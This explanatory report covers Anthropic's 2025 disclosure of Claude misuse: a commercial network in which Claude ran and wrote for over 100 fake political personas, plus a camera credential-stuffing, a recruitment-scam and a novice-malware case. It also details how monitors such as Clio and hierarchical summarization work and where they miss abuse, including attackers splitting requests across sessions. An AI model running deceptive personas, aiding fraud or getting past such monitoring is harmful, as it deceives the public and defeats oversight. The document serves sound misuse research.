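# Anthropic's March 2025 report on malicious uses of Claude

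## How Anthropic detected the misuse and came to publish it

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes four cases in which people used the company's AI models for fraud, hacking or covert political persuasion. Anthropic published it on 23 April 2025, although the title is dated March 2025. That August, in its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company called it its first threat intelligence report. Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, which take written requests, sometimes with files or images attached, and respond with text or computer code. People use Claude through a website and apps, or build it into their own software through a programming interface.

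The case Anthropic considered most novel involved a commercial operator who had Claude write for more than 100 fake political accounts and decide what each should do. Anthropic published a separate, longer paper on that case, which The Hacker News (2025) credited to the researchers Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein. The report gives the other three cases a few paragraphs each: an attempt to get into security cameras with leaked passwords, a recruitment scam, and malware built by a novice. In every case, Anthropic banned the accounts of the threat actor (the person or group behind the activity, identified or not).

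Anthropic based the bans on its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024 and applied to everyone who used Claude. The policy forbade gaining unauthorized access to computers and networks, and generating content for scams, phishing or malware. It also forbade using fake personas (invented identities given to fake accounts) to mislead people about where content comes from, and promoting any political candidate, party, issue or position. An operator paid to promote a client's politics therefore broke the policy even if every post was true.

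In August 2025, Anthropic updated its *Usage Policy* and narrowed the ban on political uses to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters, because users had complained that the old rule got in the way of policy research and civic education. The update also added a section on breaking into computers and networks, and Anthropic cited the March 2025 report as evidence of the risk. The current policy, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, bans networks of fake personas and also bans selling them as a product or service, which was the business model in the influence case.

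### What an AI company can see

Anthropic can enforce these rules only on what it observes, which is the user's request and Claude's answer. It generally can't see whether the user then posts the text, runs the code or throws it away. *Clio*, a December 2024 paper by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues on one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, lists this among the system's basic limits, along with the fact that Anthropic can't be certain from a conversation what the user intends. Conversations do include some information about the outside world, since a user who wants a reply to someone's post will usually paste in the post.

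This explains why Anthropic wrote, of each of the camera, recruitment and malware cases, "We have not confirmed successful deployment of these efforts." The sentence means that Anthropic had no proof of success. A company in its position would often have no proof either way, so the sentence is not evidence that the efforts failed.

### From single requests to patterns of use

Anthropic credited three automated methods with helping to find and investigate the cases. The oldest and simplest is the classifier, a filter that checks a user's request or the model's answer for harmful content. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers as specially instructed or trained Claude models. Several can run at once during a conversation, each looking for one type of violation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can give Claude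 extra instructions that steer its answer elsewhere, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether. Anthropic can also warn users who show a pattern of violations or close their accounts.

A classifier of this kind scores one exchange at a time, so it can miss abuse that is visible only across many exchanges. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Anthropic in February 2025, give the example of a click farm, an operation that fakes clicks on advertisements to defraud advertising systems. A request for Claude to click a button on a web page could come from a click farm or from a developer testing the page, and only the whole run of requests shows which. The same is true of political comments. A request for a short, friendly reply to a post about taxes is unremarkable unless it is part of a long series of such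 requests in the voices of dozens of invented people.

Classifiers are also built to detect the harms their makers anticipated. Sumers and colleagues reject having staff read the unflagged traffic to find other harms, because this would be impractical at the scale of a modern AI service and could threaten users' privacy.

Hierarchical summarization has two stages. First, a model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), into a few hundred. This summary follows a fixed structure and records what the user wanted, any real-world outcome, and details such as the language. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can then summarise them together, usually covering all of one user's interactions. This second summary breaks the user's activity down by type, analyses possible harms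 and cites particular interactions as evidence. It also assigns a harm level, which determines what goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer reads the summary and, if the activity looks harmful, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Anthropic built the method to monitor "computer use", a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a desktop computer. Members of its Safeguards team, which handles misuse, compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was involved. Those figures cover only the first stage. Detecting a click farm depends on the second stage, whose summaries Sumers and colleagues found "highly reliable" in practice but gave no number for. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had listed in its instructions,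 and this suggests it can catch some unforeseen harms.

Clio analyzes conversations across many users at once. For each conversation, a model extracts "facets" such as the topic and the language. Clio converts the topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups the conversations using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A model then titles and describes each cluster and arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen categories and work down to thousands of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) compared the result to Google's tracking of search trends and noted that it could also expose new threat actors.

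To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set of conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the test data, because Claude was evasive when asked to write such conversations, but the lower figure is more relevant to catching abuse.

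Clio protects privacy in four layers. First, the model leaves private details out of each conversation summary. Clio then discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. The model again leaves out private details when it describes a cluster, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, a model checked for information that could identify a person or a small group. It found such information in about 10% of the raw text, in about 1.5% after the first layer, and in none of the cluster descriptions that analysts see. The auditing model had scored 98% on a test set of 1,237 examples.

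The audit's privacy results apply only to Clio's use in research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the second and fourth layers and can trace results back to individual accounts, with access limited to a small number of authorized staff. This is practical because a minimum cluster size would filter out a ring of five accounts.

Used this way, Clio found a large group of accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. Although no single conversation broke the rules, staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were acting together, and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio on conversations about US politics before the 2024 elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its policy prohibited at the time.

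Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is no use for a single extreme case. A lone novice writing malware could easily fall below its threshold. Clio may also have been less suited to the influence network than the network's size suggests, since 100 social media accounts need not mean 100 Anthropic accounts. If one customer sent all the requests, a summary of that customer's activity would work better, and in August 2025 Anthropic listed automated influence operations among the things hierarchical summarization helps it spot. However, Anthropic credits the methods jointly in its account of the four cases and does not say which one first detected the misuse in any of them.

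### The investigators behind the filters

Anthropic described its intelligence programme as a "safety net" for finding harms that standard automated detection had missed and for adding context about how people misuse the models. The Clio paper gives some idea of why this is needed. Tamkin and colleagues compared the automated classifiers' flags with a separate rating of how worrying each cluster of conversations was. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and job applications, and harmless programming questions that touched on security. They also missed most conversations in one cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, flagging only 31%.

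Two of the four cases resemble those false alarms. The recruitment fraudsters asked Claude to make their English sound native, as many honest people do. The actor behind the camera case asked for help tidying up a scraping tool, a program that collects data from websites. Anthropic conceded that some of these techniques have legitimate uses and said it had relied on the full context of the activity to judge it as misuse. People still do most of that judging, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a Clio cluster alone.

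According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, investigators also compare an account's behaviour with typical usage to find unusual activity such as sudden spikes, check internal data against outside reporting, and watch the forums and messaging channels where criminals gather. Anthropic described a similar process in 2026. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as sources of leads. Investigators then work out what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They ban the accounts, pass their findings to the teams that build classifiers and policies, and share them with governments and other companies when relevant. In an April 2026 statement on elections, Anthropic also described using automated classifiers alongside a dedicated team that investigates coordinated abuse.

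### Earlier disclosures, and the choice of cases

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main competitor, published reports of this kind before Anthropic did. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), it announced that it had stopped five influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. That October, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), in which it reported disrupting more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year.

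OpenAI used that report to explain what an AI company can add to other people's investigations. Threat actors mostly used its models after they had obtained email addresses and social-media accounts but before they released finished posts or malware, so an AI company sees a stage that email providers and social networks do not. In August 2024, Microsoft exposed a set of websites belonging to an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI followed the lead to related ChatGPT accounts and found that the same people were producing posts for X and Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, then tied the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, a connection nobody had publicly made before.

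The October report also shows that detection can depend on outsiders. OpenAI found the accounts of SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based hacking group, after a tip that the group was sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI wrote that AI tools had cut some steps of the analysis from days to minutes, but that the work still needed intensive human judgment throughout.

OpenAI's report found modest harm. OpenAI saw no meaningful breakthrough in anyone's ability to create new malware or build a viral audience. It placed all the election-related operations in the second category of the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The deceptive activity that spread furthest was a hoax falsely presented as involving AI. Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) also described the effect on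 that year's elections as modest. Anthropic's report, six months later, was shorter and named none of the actors. It added a case in which the operator had let the model make some of the decisions as well as do the writing.

How far the four cases generalise depends on how Anthropic picked them, and its explanations are in tension. It called the cases "representative of broader patterns" in its monitoring, but it also said it had chosen them because they "clearly illustrate emerging trends". Cases chosen for clarity can show that a kind of misuse exists, but not how common it is. Anthropic mentioned that it had left out other activity, and it did not say how many accounts it had banned or reviewed in total. It later described the cases in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, differently, saying that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel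 it had found.

Anthropic could choose cases to publish only from the misuse it had caught. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove the absence of a behaviour, and a careful actor who spread work across several companies' models would be even harder to detect. The four cases therefore do not show how common misuse of Claude was, or whether political manipulation was more common than fraud.

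## The network of political accounts run for paying clients

Anthropic called the network of political accounts an "influence-as-a-service" operation because the operator ran it for paying clients. The accounts were on X and Facebook, and each had a persona with its own political views. The Hacker News quotes further details from Lebedev, Moix and Klein's longer paper, *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms*.

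### How the system worked

The operator stored the personas in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that a program can find or change it. A persona's record might have labels for home country, political leanings and tone. Lebedev, Moix and Klein wrote that the operator could track and update each persona's attributes, past interactions and narrative themes across many accounts at once. The records also helped keep each persona consistent across X and Facebook.

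By default, a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. It might write a persona as a cautious accountant on Monday, then give the same persona a new job and the opposite politics on Tuesday. Software can prevent this by sending the persona's record with every request, and the operator's system presumably did something similar.

Even a short persona record can shape what a model writes. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) defined eight personas by ideology, communication style, tone and stance, and gave each an age and a gender. Four small language models then wrote 11,520 replies in these personas to discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model did. However, a version of one of the four models did all the scoring, with no human ratings,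 and the experiment did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone.

In the network Anthropic found, Claude wrote content and also decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore each post by another user that the system presented, depending on the client's political aims. Anthropic calls a model in this role an "orchestrator". Ignoring some posts helps an operator because an account that reacts to everything soon looks automated.

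If the choice was to comment, Claude wrote the comment in the persona's voice and native language. Claude doesn't generate images, so it wrote prompts for two popular image-generation tools and evaluated the results. When other users accused an account of being a bot, the operator's instructions were to answer with humor or sarcasm. A joke probably works better than an earnest denial, which invites people to look more closely.

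In an invented example, a café owner in Belgium complains on Facebook about new European packaging rules. The operator's software passes the post to Claude with the record of "Elise", a fictional business consultant whose assigned theme is that the United Arab Emirates is an easier place to run a company. Claude chooses to comment and writes two sentences in French, sympathizing about the paperwork and mentioning a friend who opened a shop in Dubai. It also writes a prompt for a picture of the shop and rejects the first result because the lettering on the sign is garbled. The software publishes the comment and adds the exchange to Elise's record. It then passes Claude the same post with the record of "Tomas", whose theme is energy security, and Claude chooses to ignore it. Later, when someone tells Elise that she sounds like a bot, the account replies with a joke about her unfinished tax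 return.

Anthropic reported each type of decision in this example. The details of how the software collects and publishes posts are assumptions, and so is the idea that no person approves Elise's comments.

### The clients' messages

The operator ran at least four campaigns on the same framework. According to The Hacker News, some personas promoted the United Arab Emirates as a better place to do business and criticized European regulation. Others talked about energy security to European audiences and cultural identity to Iranian ones. Personas also supported Albanian figures, attacked opposition figures in an unnamed European country, and promoted development projects and politicians in Kenya. Some of these themes may have belonged to the same campaign. Anthropic said that all the clients were outside the United States.

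The range of themes is the main public evidence that the operation was a business. Anthropic wrote that the activity "suggests a commercial service". This inference is reasonable because few governments or political movements would have an interest in Kenyan politicians, Albanian politics and European business rules all at once, while a contractor with several customers might.

Such contractors existed before language models. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which private sellers offer everything from inflated popularity figures to full influence operations, at remarkably low prices. A standard format for personas suits this business because the operator can keep the same software and change the records and themes for each new client.

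### Why the posts were moderate

None of the network's content went viral. Anthropic concluded that the operator put long-term engagement ahead of quick popularity. The personas expressed moderate political views.

This makes commercial sense. Extreme posts attract complaints, and viral posts attract journalists and the platform's investigators. An account with a year of posts about local business has a believable history, which the operator loses if the platform bans it. Schroeder and colleagues explain that platforms generally detect coordinated accounts by looking for activity too similar to be independent. A hundred personas with different voices, each reacting to different posts, are harder to catch this way than a hundred accounts that paste the same slogan.

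Keeping a persona moderate may take some effort, though. In Olejnik's experiment, personas kept more strictly to their ideology and produced more extreme content when they answered a counter-argument than when they replied to an original post. An operator whose accounts argue with real people would face the same tendency. Olejnik also suggests that AI personas' consistency across subjects could make them detectable, because real people are less consistent.

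Anthropic argued that the case calls for new ways to evaluate influence operations that work by building relationships and joining communities. By the usual measures, such as views and shares, this network would count as a failure. Those measures may underrate a slow campaign, but a slow campaign that is working can look the same for a long time as one that nobody notices. The operator's choices suggest a patient strategy but don't show whether it worked.

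### Reach and attribution

The network engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts, meaning accounts run by real people. These people did not necessarily reply, agree or even notice, since a persona can engage with someone just by liking a post. The number is also more modest per persona. If the total were 20,000 accounts, that would be about 200 for each of 100 personas.

Anthropic did not show that the network changed anyone's opinion, and even a large audience would not settle whether it did. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

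Anthropic did not publicly identify the operator or the clients. It wrote that the narratives were "consistent with what we expect from state affiliated campaigns", but said it had not confirmed this attribution. "Consistent with" is a weak claim, meaning only that the evidence does not rule out a state. The narratives would point towards a state only if other clients were unlikely to want the same posts, and here they might well want them. For example, a trade association could pay to promote the Emirates, an energy company could pay for posts about energy security, and a Kenyan politician could pay for praise.

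To attribute a campaign to a government, investigators need evidence of who ordered it, such as payments, contracts, messages or accounts that can be traced to an institution. When Anthropic linked three operations to Iranian state institutions in September 2026, it had documents with official branding and users who had named their employers. A commercial operator makes such evidence harder to find because the client never has to use the accounts. Anthropic notes that this gives clients plausible deniability. The operator might not know who the real client is if the order came through another agency.

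The use of Claude is weak evidence that the operator was a contractor rather than an intelligence agency. Olejnik argues that covert operations can't safely rely on another company's servers, since the company may discover their aims and targets, as Anthropic did here. A contractor might accept that risk more readily. But a state can't be ruled out, as OpenAI had already found people from an Iranian influence operation using ChatGPT in 2024.

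### How new it was

Anthropic's claim of novelty rested on Claude's role in deciding what the accounts did. Two earlier networks help to test it.

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University described one of them in *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), seven months before Anthropic's report. They found at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users about US elections. The accounts posed as conservatives, supported Donald Trump, attacked Democratic candidates for the Senate and took sides in two Republican primaries. They also posted replies about sports, probably as camouflage. Together, they had published more than 130,000 posts since January 2024.

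The Clemson network was several times larger than the one Anthropic found, and it also consisted of AI-written personas that responded to real people's posts. It too drew little response. By mid-September 2024 its posts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost or like for every 23 posts, although a typical post got several dozen views. Linvill and Warren could not identify the operator. They thought it highly unlikely that a lone enthusiast ran the network, and the choice of targets did not suggest a foreign state to them, so a domestic campaign remained possible.

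Researchers learned much of what they knew about the system from its mistakes. In May 2024, a post from one account identified it as an AI model trained by OpenAI. In June, the network switched to Dolphin, a model adjusted to refuse fewer requests. Dolphin often ended posts with notes about its instructions, such as one stating that the reply did not mention gambling or exceed the character limit. In another post, the model apologized for being unable to write the tweet.

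These leaks suggest a simpler system than the one Anthropic described. The leaked instructions cover how to write a reply, with no sign that the model could choose to like a post or ignore it. The system published the model's refusals, so it seems that no person or program was checking the output. The Clemson accounts also never answered people who replied to them, whereas the operator using Claude had prepared its personas for at least one kind of awkward conversation. Linvill and Warren could see only the published posts, not the software, so they could not rule out a more elaborate selection process.

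The other comparison is Meliorator, a software package that affiliates of the Russian state broadcaster RT used to run fake accounts on X. US, Dutch and Canadian agencies described it in the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). RT had access to it as early as 2022. An operator chose a type of persona, and the software filled in details such as location, politics and biography. The developers called these identities "souls". Their automated actions, listed separately as "thoughts", included liking, sharing, reposting and commenting on other people's posts. JSON files controlled the personas, as they did in the network Anthropic found.

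Structured persona records and automated likes and comments were both in use before 2025. But Meliorator's actions followed automated scenarios, and the agencies did not describe a language model judging each post. The software could answer direct messages but generally did not, because it would then have to respond in real time.

Anthropic's claim still holds in a narrow form after these comparisons. A general-purpose language model read individual posts, chose how each persona should react, and wrote the response, which replaces some of the work of a person who reads the feed and decides what to answer. Two comparisons can't prove that nobody had done this before, especially since outside researchers rarely see an operator's software.

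### How autonomous it was

Anthropic wrote that users were beginning to run such systems "semi-autonomously". Schroeder and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2025 when they defined a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The network meets some of these more clearly than others.

| Property of a swarm | What the network did | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identities and memory | Kept records of each persona's attributes and past interactions | Yes |
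| Shared objectives, with varied tone and content | Used different personas to push a client's themes, under the operator's central control | Mostly |
| Real-time adaptation to engagement, platform cues and human responses | Reacted to individual posts and joked about bot accusations | Partly |
| Minimal human oversight | Let Claude make tactical choices, with an unclear amount of human checking | Unclear |
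| Ability to work across platforms | Ran accounts on X and Facebook | Yes |

A swarm would learn from the results of its posts as well as react to individual posts. It might notice, for example, that complaints about paperwork drew more replies than praise of Dubai, and shift all of its personas towards paperwork. Anthropic's summary describes decisions about individual posts but no such learning. Even the sarcastic answers to accusations followed an instruction from the operator. One model can also play a hundred personas from different records, so they need not be a hundred separate agents.

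*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) refined the idea into four levels. At the first level, people use AI to write, translate or vary their messages. At the second, coordinated personas have distinct identities but remain largely under human direction. At the third, groups of agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the researchers treat as speculative, swarms also revise their own intermediate goals.

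The network best fits the level of coordinated personas. Claude's choices about individual posts bring it somewhat closer to the next level, but the clients' themes and the framework came from people. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish swarms from centrally managed networks of synthetic personas, and treat features such as coordination and adaptation as matters of degree.

They also found no clear evidence, as of October 2026, that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe such swarms as mainly experimental, although they are quickly becoming cheaper and easier to build. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which AI writes, translates and varies messages in bulk while people supply judgment, credible accounts and knowledge of local politics.

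Their paper focuses on Mali and Ethiopia. It bases this expectation partly on the fact that language models perform worse in many African languages than in English, and that a grammatical sentence can still strike local readers as wrong. The same problem would have given an operator who wanted convincing personas for the Kenyan campaign good reason to keep someone who knew the country involved.

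## The camera, recruitment and malware cases

In the other three cases, people used Claude to write code or edit text for kinds of crime that predate language models. Anthropic called the actor in the camera case sophisticated, the recruitment fraudsters moderately sophisticated, and the malware builder a novice. These differences matter because one of the report's two main lessons is that AI can let less skilled people do work that used to require expertise.

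### Leaked passwords and security cameras

The actor in the camera case wanted to get into other people's security cameras with leaked usernames and passwords. Trying leaked passwords in bulk is called credential stuffing. It works because many people use the same password for several services, so a password leaked from a shopping site may also open an email account or a camera. The attacker needs a supply of passwords and a list of places to try them.

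For the passwords, the actor used commercial services that sell access to leaked data and private groups that trade stealer logs, which are files of passwords and other data that malicious software has copied from infected computers. Claude rewrote the actor's scraping toolkit to make it easier to maintain, wrote scripts to collect target web addresses, and helped build a system to process posts from stealer-log groups on the messaging app Telegram. It also improved the search features. The actor already had the data sources and could already program, so Claude probably saved time more than it supplied knowledge.

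Security companies also need scrapers and search pages for stealer logs, which they collect to warn people whose passwords have leaked. Anthropic judged from the context that this actor's requests were misuse, because the aim was to get into devices without permission.

Judging a request by its context works only if the user reveals enough of that context. In September 2026, Anthropic described an Iranian actor who built malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less reliable when the actor split the work into small tasks across separate sessions.

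Anthropic did not say whose cameras the 2025 actor was targeting or whether the actor gained access to any. The aim was realistic, since a suspected Russian espionage group in the September 2026 report gained access to victims' live video by exploiting flaws in camera-streaming services. That group used a different method, and Anthropic reported no link to the 2025 actor.

### Recruiters who wrote like native speakers

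The recruitment fraudsters posed as hiring managers from real companies and tried to get personal information from job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. Job seekers make good targets because real employers also ask for addresses, work histories and identity documents.

The fraudsters wrote clumsy English, so they gave Claude their drafts and asked it to rewrite them as a native speaker would. Anthropic called this "real-time language sanitization". Claude also made their recruitment stories more convincing, wrote interview questions and formatted messages to look legitimate. Anthropic did not confirm that anyone fell for the scam.

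Poor English is a useful warning sign because it is hard to hide in a live conversation. A fraudster can copy the first message from a real job advertisement, but then has to answer the applicant's questions, and a sudden drop in grammar looks suspicious. With Claude, every reply can be as polished as the first. The sign may have been weaker for these victims anyway, since many of them were presumably not native English speakers either. Applicants can still check the sender's address or contact the company directly, and better grammar does not help a fraudster pass those checks.

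Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a service that offered similar help, a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that generated messages for romance scams. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. As in the recruitment case, the bot let people write persuasively in a language they did not speak well.

### The novice's malware

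The actor in the malware case had limited coding skills and developed two sets of tools with Claude's help. One was a toolkit that started with basic functions, probably obtained ready-made, and grew to include facial recognition and scanning of the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only through anonymity software. Anthropic said the actor was developing tools for doxing (publishing someone's private information to harm them) and for controlling other people's computers remotely.

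The other was a malware builder, a program that produces malicious files for its user. It began by generating simple scripts and later gained a graphical interface. Anthropic said the later version focused on evading security software and keeping access to infected computers. A builder can do more damage than a single malicious file because its maker can pass it on to people with even less skill, although Anthropic did not report that this happened.

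Anthropic did not identify any intended victims. It described the builder's files as "undetectable" but did not report any tests against security software, so the word may describe the actor's goal more than the result.

### What Anthropic's evidence says about harm

Anthropic did not confirm a successful deployment in any of the three cases, so the cases are evidence of what people tried to do and what Claude helped them make, but give no basis for estimating victims or losses.

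Evidence from outside an AI company's service can narrow this gap. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking developer whose malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The files came from Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which Anthropic took as a sign of possible active use. This was not proof, because malware developers may upload their own files to see whether security software detects them.

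A company still has good reason to act before anyone is hurt. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic study of banned accounts, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. They add these parts instead of multiplying them, because multiplication would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. This makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but a high score does not show that anyone was harmed. The researchers also say that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

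### Whether AI makes novices more capable

Only the malware case clearly fits the lesson about less skilled people. The actor in the camera case could already program, and the recruitment fraudsters' weakness was their English.

Anthropic saw the novice's tools improve over time. This is good evidence that the novice used AI and ended up with better tools, but it doesn't show that the novice needed AI to get them. They might instead have learned to program, paid a developer or downloaded a finished malware builder.

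Ready-made tools are a serious alternative to AI coding tools. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied 97,895 discussion threads from cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They found that less skilled users got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and that most of the benefit went to people who could already program. The researchers then looked at threads up to July 2026 and found that forum users had begun to adopt Claude widely for coding, but beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. But open forums give a limited view, since some criminals talk only in private groups and those who succeed may keep quiet.

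#### The cases from August 2025

Anthropic went further in August 2025, when it described a UK-based seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 per package and appeared unable to build or fix the difficult parts without Claude. In a shorter summary, Anthropic first wrote that the seller "appears to have been dependent on AI" and then stated outright that they "could not" do this work without Claude.

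The cautious wording is better because conversations show what people ask for, which may be much less than they can do. An expert might ask a model to write encryption code just to save time. The developer whose files appeared on VirusTotal had strong knowledge of Windows and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. The most damaging case in the August report also involved someone Anthropic called sophisticated. This criminal used Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, to steal data and extort victims, targeting at least 17 organizations and sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

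Very basic questions are stronger evidence that users depend on Claude. Anthropic found that North Korean workers were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. They seemed unable to do simple programming or write professional messages without Claude. Anthropic illustrated this with simulated requests, such as questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiley meant. About 80% of the workers' use of Claude was consistent with holding down a job.

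North Korea was already running this scheme before language models existed, using workers who had trained for years. AI may have let the regime use people it would previously have had to train. Anthropic concluded that AI had eliminated this training bottleneck, but it did not publish the number of workers before and after the scheme adopted AI, which would have shown how much difference this made.

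#### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to classify. The most common use, found in 560 accounts, was developing malware, as the novice did. The share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, although the researchers say better detection may have contributed.

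Technical skill correlated only weakly with the other parts of the risk score (0.28) and accounted for about 8% of the variation. This fits the idea that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, but the correlation would also be weak if investigators could not judge skill accurately from conversations. The study had no comparison group of criminals working without AI, so it cannot show what less skilled criminals would have achieved on their own.

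#### Experiments with and without AI

A randomized trial can provide that comparison. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the research institute RAND ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave AI tools to half of the 157 participants and asked all of them to attempt simulated attacks.

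On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices benefited most at the start, where AI seemed to give them basic skills or the motivation to carry on. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, which slowed them down.

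The trial suggests that chatbots in 2025 gave novices some help but did not turn them into experts. It is an imperfect test of the malware case, because the participants attacked systems rather than building tools, and they had only eight hours.

Newer models soon made this result out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck. A novice with this kind of agent can skip much of the learning, because the agent carries out the attack. But the simulated systems had no defenders to notice and respond, so real networks could be considerably harder to attack.

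#### Confirmed attacks and fraud in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had evidence of one person using AI to do serious damage. A French-speaking activist attacked 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organizations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist also used tens of millions of stolen records to build a site where visitors could look up people connected to a political movement by name. The novice in the 2025 report had also been building doxing tools, but the activist put one into use.

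Anthropic summed up the trend as "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The activist's case partly supports this, since one person did work that would previously have taken a team, but Anthropic did not establish how skilled that person was beforehand. In the report's cyber cases, Anthropic found mostly familiar methods, with AI doing the work of finding targets, writing tools and sorting stolen data, which helps experts as well as novices. Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, but it could observe only what happened with AI.

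Fraudsters who used AI still needed people for some jobs. Anthropic found that a Chinese company had used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on a network of dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The company told users that everyone on the apps was human. It also recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, to handle live video calls and follow users on social media. The recruitment fraudsters of 2025 might have needed similar help if an applicant had asked for a video interview.

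## Reception, and what later influence operations showed

### Press coverage and Incident 1054

Security and technology news sites covered Anthropic's report in late April and May 2025, usually leading with the political network. Most followed Anthropic's text closely, but some headlines went beyond it. The Hacker News used the phrase "Global Influence Campaign" in its headline, and DevX titled its article *Claude AI used in global manipulation campaign*. Both headlines suggest a single worldwide effort, but Anthropic had found at least four campaigns for clients with different aims. Candid.Technology's headline referred to "hundreds" of fake personas, though its article gave the correct figure of more than 100.

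Some outlets overstated the smaller cases too. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* said that the novice's use of Claude had "worked". The novice's tools improved, but Anthropic had not confirmed that anyone used them. Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Report Sheds Light on Emerging Threats from Generative AI Misuse* said that the actors had "successfully circumvented" safety measures. Claude helped them, but many of their requests, such as polishing a recruiter's English, looked so ordinary that there may have been no safeguard to circumvent.

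The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, combined all four cases in *Incident 1054*. According to the entry's description, Anthropic could not confirm deployment, but another field lists camera owners, job seekers and people targeted by malware as harmed, under the label "Alleged". Of the five reports cited, one is Anthropic's own and the other four are articles about it, so none is independent confirmation. An automated system classified the entry under disinformation, surveillance and influence, although three of the four cases involved hacking or fraud.

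### What Anthropic left out

The security researcher Thomas Roccia made a more substantial criticism in *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!* (2025), on his blog SecurityBreak. He called the report "super interesting" and praised the work behind it, but thought it gave threat analysts too little to act on. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web domains, file fingerprints or account names that let others detect the same actor.

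Roccia listed other details he had hoped to find. Anthropic gave no IP addresses or account details, and did not say which credentials the camera actor had accessed or which industries the fake recruiters had targeted. It showed screenshots and sample content from the influence network but named none of the accounts. For the malware case, it published no code or server details. Roccia most wanted the prompts the actors had typed into Claude.

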